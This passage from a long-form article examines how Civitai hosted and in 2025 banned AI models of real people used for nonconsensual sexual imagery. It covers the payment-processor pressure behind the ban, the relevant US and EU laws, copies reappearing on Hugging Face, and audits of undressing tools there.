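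Maier's figure therefore looks far too low. Civitai may have later rated some older images more strictly, and software of this kind tends to rate pictures of women too strictly, but neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap between less than 20 percent and 56 percent. The 60 percent figure he objected to was much closer, although it came from a small sample of test images.

These percentages include PG-13 images, a category that covers revealing clothes and violence, so they don't establish that 80 percent of the images were pornographic. The bounty study counted only R and above and found lower percentages. The higher percentages also don't measure how many images showed real people. About 30 percent of the models on Civitai were tagged "anime", twice the share of add-on files flagged as depicting a real person.

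### The images nobody could count

These figures don't show what users did with the models, so they can't confirm or refute 404 Media's stronger claims. Its first report inferred the scale of the problem from the popularity of the tools, and its journalists later described nonconsensual pornography of real people as the main use of the site.

No one can calculate the number of sexual images from the download figures. If 1 percent of the 14.9 million downloads led to sexual images, with ten images each, the total would be about 1.5 million. If half did, with a hundred images each, it would be 745 million. Both sets of assumptions are invented, and nothing in the Oxford data favors one over the other. Civitai has no record of what people generate with downloaded models, and Hawkins and colleagues write that statistics on this are unlikely to become available elsewhere. For ethical reasons,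 they did not test the models by generating images themselves.

The bounty study has the same limitation. It recorded what people requested in public but not what they made with the results, so it can't show how many, if any, of the 299 non-explicit requests led to pornography.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, counted AI-generated images and videos on one section of the anonymous message board 4chan, where users ask others to make sexual images of real people. They collected 41 days of posts, from January 27 to March 8, 2026. They used software to sort the pictures, first for sexual content and then for signs of AI. They counted all the videos because more than 98 percent of a sample of 200 were AI-generated and sexual. The total was 15,902 images and 8,203 videos, close to 600 items a day.

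About 56 percent of the items depicted non-celebrities, a category that excluded anyone with more than 10,000 followers on a single platform. The software that classified them was 88 percent accurate on a test set, so the exact share is uncertain. Cui and colleagues contrast the 56 percent figure with 4.7 percent in earlier research. Some of the difference arises because a major source of the earlier evidence was a website that allowed only depictions of celebrities.

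By contrast, the fine-tuned models that the 4chan users shared overwhelmingly depicted female celebrities. This fits the idea that public collections of models mostly endanger famous women. By 2026, people who wanted images of someone they knew had other tools, some of which needed only one photograph and no model of that person.

The 4chan count shows that people make these images in large numbers, often of private individuals, but not how much Civitai contributed. The site had banned models of real people eight months earlier, although copies that users had already downloaded still worked. The researchers' software estimated that base models from the Stable Diffusion family had produced about 42 percent of the images. But Stable Diffusion was available from many places, and identifying the base model does not show where the user got anything else used to make the picture.

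## The payment companies, the 2025 ban and where the models went

At the start of 2025, more than a year after 404 Media's first report, Civitai still hosted tens of thousands of models of real people. It banned them all in May, with a deadline of about a week, because it needed a company to process its users' card payments.

### Why a card processor can set the rules

Civitai depends on other companies to take credit card payments. When someone buys Buzz by card, a payment processor sends the charge through Civitai's bank, and a network such as Visa or Mastercard connects that bank to the buyer's. The networks set rules for every merchant that takes their cards, and they can fine a merchant's bank when the merchant breaks those rules. The bank and the processor therefore have good reason to drop a risky merchant, since the fees it pays may be worth less than a single fine.

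Since 2021, Mastercard has required sites that sell pornography to document the age, identity and consent of everyone shown, and to review material before publication. Civitai could not collect signed forms from the people depicted in its users' models, as a film studio can from its performers. Most of those people had probably never heard of the site.

Civitai had found other suppliers after OctoML left in 2023, but replacing a payment processor was harder. Processors all connect to the same few card networks, so a site that one processor rejects is likely to face the same objections from the next.

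### January to May 2025

In an October 2025 announcement, Civitai (2025) said the trouble began in January, when payment processors told it to remove all NSFW content or lose the ability to take payments. By this account, better moderation would not have been enough. Civitai did not name the processors, so their account is missing.

Civitai tried a compromise in April. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site had banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people, and fetishes involving bodily fluids. Civitai also stopped people from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find. Oddly, most of the banned categories covered scenes that could be entirely invented, while the models of real people stayed on the site.

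That spring, 404 Media also reported that Civitai's own tools still produced nonconsensual sexual video, which the company blamed on a "configuration issue". Even if that was the cause, the videos came from a service that Civitai controlled.

The April changes did not satisfy the processor. On May 20, *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told Civitai's users that they would soon be unable to buy Buzz or start a membership by card. It urged them to buy annual memberships and bulk Buzz before the deadline, and said the company had "months of runway". The processor left on May 22, a day early and without warning. Civitai explained that some payment companies consider generative AI sites high-risk, especially those that allow explicit content, even if the content is legal and moderated. When users asked why the company didn't reverse the April bans, since they had failed, it replied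 that specialist processors would not begin talks without them.

Two days after announcing the loss of card payments, Civitai banned all models and images of real people. The ban covered private individuals as well as celebrities, and even mild images such as fan art of a film character with the actor's face. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be finished that week. It also cited "an increasingly strict regulatory landscape", naming the Take It Down Act in the United States and the European Union's AI Act. The company hoped to restore some models once it could verify consent.

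### What the two laws require

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated images realistic enough to pass for photographs. Since May 19, 2026, websites that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

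Both parts of the act concern images. The definition it borrows from older law includes data that can be converted into an image, so a lawyer might argue that it covers models. But a LoRA of a face contains no particular picture, and it can produce a passport photo as easily as a nude. Someone who finds a model of herself online can probably use the 48-hour procedure against a sexual sample image on the model's page, but not against the model itself.

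The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, deals with deepfakes mainly through labeling. Companies that provide generators must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect, and businesses that publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. These provisions do not prohibit models of real people. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that by July 2026 the EU was also close to banning apps that digitally undress people.

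Neither law required Civitai to delete a model that could make an ordinary portrait of an actor, and the American removal duty did not take effect until a year after the company announced its ban. The laws may have made payment companies more nervous about deepfakes, but the payment talks explain the one-week deadline much better. Maiberg also gave some of the credit to 404 Media's reporting. That is plausible, since anyone at a payment company who looked up Civitai would have found the coverage, but the company's announcements do not mention it.

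Regulation had a more direct effect in Britain. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* cites a list of sites that closed or blocked visitors because of the country's Online Safety Act. According to the list, Civitai cut off British visitors on July 25, 2025.

### What Civitai deleted

The Zurich researchers, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had copied Civitai's model data in January 2025, so they could later check which models had disappeared. They gave Maiberg the list. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the policy change.

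That is many more than the 33,804 flagged add-on files the researchers counted in January. New uploads account for part of the difference. If users kept adding about 2,400 a month, as they had in December, the total would have reached roughly 43,000 by late May. The rest may be models that Civitai had not flagged earlier, or uploads may have sped up.

Wagner and Cetinic also tried to identify the people the models depicted. They gave the names to three language models and kept only answers that at least two agreed on, which left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. The most common countries were the United States, Britain and Japan, and the Japanese group included a large number of voice actors. The method works only for people with a public record, so it could not identify private individuals.

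The ban left models of sexual acts and anatomy in place, as long as they did not reproduce a particular person. In January, one of the site's 30 most downloaded add-on files had a name that *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* links to "nudification", altering photographs of clothed people so that they appear naked. Users had downloaded it 363,060 times. The method that 404 Media described in 2023 needed a model of a real person and a model of sexual content, and Civitai had now stopped supplying the first kind.

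### Where the models went

Users started copying models off the site before the ban, when Civitai first told them that its payment processor was pressuring it. They organized on a Discord server, which had more than 100 members by late May. Civitai had said that uploaders would keep access to their own files for a short time, but Maiberg found that the models had already disappeared from public view. One member of the project complained of "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up". A post by a prolific maker in a Telegram channel for nonconsensual pornography is better evidence that the ban hurt its intended targets than anything Civitai published. The maker wrote, "The removal of those models really affect me".

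In July 2025, Maiberg checked the Zurich list against the archivists' index and found that the archivists had put more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. By then the Discord server had hundreds of members, some of whom shared software for moving the files in batches. The copies had generic names such as "Test model", so visitors to Hugging Face could not tell that they reproduced real people or find them by searching for a celebrity.

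About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared within two months. The true share is probably higher, because Maiberg could find only models that were on one site and that the archivists had listed. Still, the ban made the models less convenient to get. Newcomers to Civitai had been able to browse celebrities by popularity and read reviews, but to find the models on Hugging Face they first had to know that the archive existed.

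Maiberg had expected makers to move to Civitai's competitors, but payment companies were also pressing at least one of them. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a similar site, was "temporarily" restricting pornographic material and models of celebrities, and that it gave the same reason as Civitai. Hugging Face may have escaped this pressure because companies and universities use it for all kinds of AI, so a processor has less reason to think of it as a pornography site.

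### Hugging Face's rules and their enforcement

Hawkins and colleagues had concluded that Hugging Face's rules prohibited models of people who had not consented. 404 Media read the policy more narrowly. It quoted a ban on "Sexual Content used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", but found nothing that explicitly forbade a model of a real person, since such a model makes sexual images only if someone uses it to do so. Two of the models that users had copied depicted the Russian president, which someone might well want for satire.

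404 Media's reading fits the clause it quoted better, because the clause's consent requirement applies to sexual content. Even on that reading, some material on Hugging Face clearly broke the rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models with explicit file names, made for generating pornography of female celebrities. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment or to questions about how it would moderate the models copied from Civitai.

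A year later the nonprofit AI Forensics tested Spaces, a different part of Hugging Face where people can run AI tools in a web browser. Seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools removed a woman's clothes when the researchers asked in plain words. The group's report, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), also covers Spaces the researchers set up themselves to see what people would ask for. Seventy-three percent of the requests were sexual, and 83 percent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. The researchers reported that 6.7 percent targeted a minor. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3 percent showed any sign of moderating their output.

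These tools edit a photograph and need no model of the person in it, so the audit does not show what happened to the files from Civitai. It shows that Hugging Face enforced its policy very weakly, even against uses the policy plainly prohibited. It also suggests that a ban on models of real people would protect fewer people in 2026 than it would have in 2023.

Officials responded within days. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities. In the United States, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a July 30 letter to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, that repeated the researchers' conclusion that the company had "virtually no safeguards" against nonconsensual intimate imagery.

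### Civitai after the ban

Banning content that depicts real people did not bring card payments back to Civitai's main site. Civitai turned to gift cards and cryptocurrency, and the number of users buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. Activity fell less. In *Beyond the Peak* (2025), a Civitai user compared the first four days of July with the same days in the previous four months and found that users had published 12 percent fewer images and videos. The sample is small and includes an American holiday, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of losing card payments.

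The company regained card payments by separating its explicit content from the rest. In August it introduced Civitai Green, a filtered view of the site, and in October it made this a separate site with its own currency and card payments through the processor Stripe. On the original site, users could no longer pay for explicit images with the free Buzz they earned. Civitai presented this partly as a safety measure, since people testing the filters with harmful requests tended to rely on free Buzz.

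In the same announcement, the company promised software that would let anyone run a Civitai community under their own rules, so that no payment processor or government could shut it down. Civitai had introduced its ban on real people because it needed card payments. A community that took only cryptocurrency would not face that pressure, and Civitai did not say whether such a community would have to keep the ban.

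In April 2026, Civitai rearranged its sites again, making civitai.com the safe-for-work site and moving explicit content to a new address, civitai.red. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* says that civitai.red takes only cryptocurrency, though Sogni is a competitor with an interest in making Civitai look inconvenient. Both sites were running in November 2026. According to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which copies the company's weekly updates, a model can have a different title and cover on each site, but the two listings share files. Software checks the civitai.com listing for mature content.

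Because the files are shared, a model of a real person that Civitai deletes should disappear from both sites. It is unclear how many such models Civitai misses. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) lists "Celebrity and POI detection" (POI stands for person of interest) among the company's safeguards. Software can compare a face with those of known celebrities, but Maiberg pointed out that it would not recognize someone who is not well known.

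In November 2026 the company also introduced paid commissions, which let users hire an approved creator to make a LoRA, for example. The buyer's Buzz is held until they accept the work. Commissions closely resemble the old bounties, except that the buyer chooses the maker. This similarity is a reason to test the ban on private requests as well as public listings, particularly since researchers had found bounties for real people still on the site long after Civitai prohibited them.

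### The case against leaving it to payment companies

The 2025 changes hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. The ban made no exception for satire, fan art or people who had trained a model on their own face. The pool of money for paying makers on the site shrank, because Civitai funded it from the previous month's revenue. People who had used free Buzz to make explicit pictures of invented characters now had to pay, although those pictures harmed no identifiable person.

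A broader objection is that a payment company forced the decision. 404 Media, which had done more than anyone to expose the problem, called payment processors "the ultimate arbiter" of what people could easily publish online. Civitai's processor never publicly explained its demands, and users had no way to appeal. By Civitai's account, the January ultimatum was about explicit content in general, not deepfakes in particular. A processor that can force a website to ban drawings of hypnosis can also force it to ban other lawful material, for reasons that may have nothing to do with protecting anyone.

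The objection is strong against the April bans and the January ultimatum but weaker against the ban on real people, because Civitai had had almost two years to act on its own. During that time it kept distributing the models and relied on image rules and filters that did not stop the abuse. Civitai could also have moved faster. It said that software it adopted in March 2025 let it apply the processors' new content rules within hours.

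Exempting people who had consented would have been fairer, but Civitai couldn't check consent. It had to either remove some harmless models or keep offering tens of thousands whose subjects had probably never agreed to them. Removal was the better choice. The payment companies forced that choice without having to justify it to anyone. A court could have heard from the people depicted and the models' makers, but the Take It Down Act gives the people depicted a claim against images and probably none against the models.
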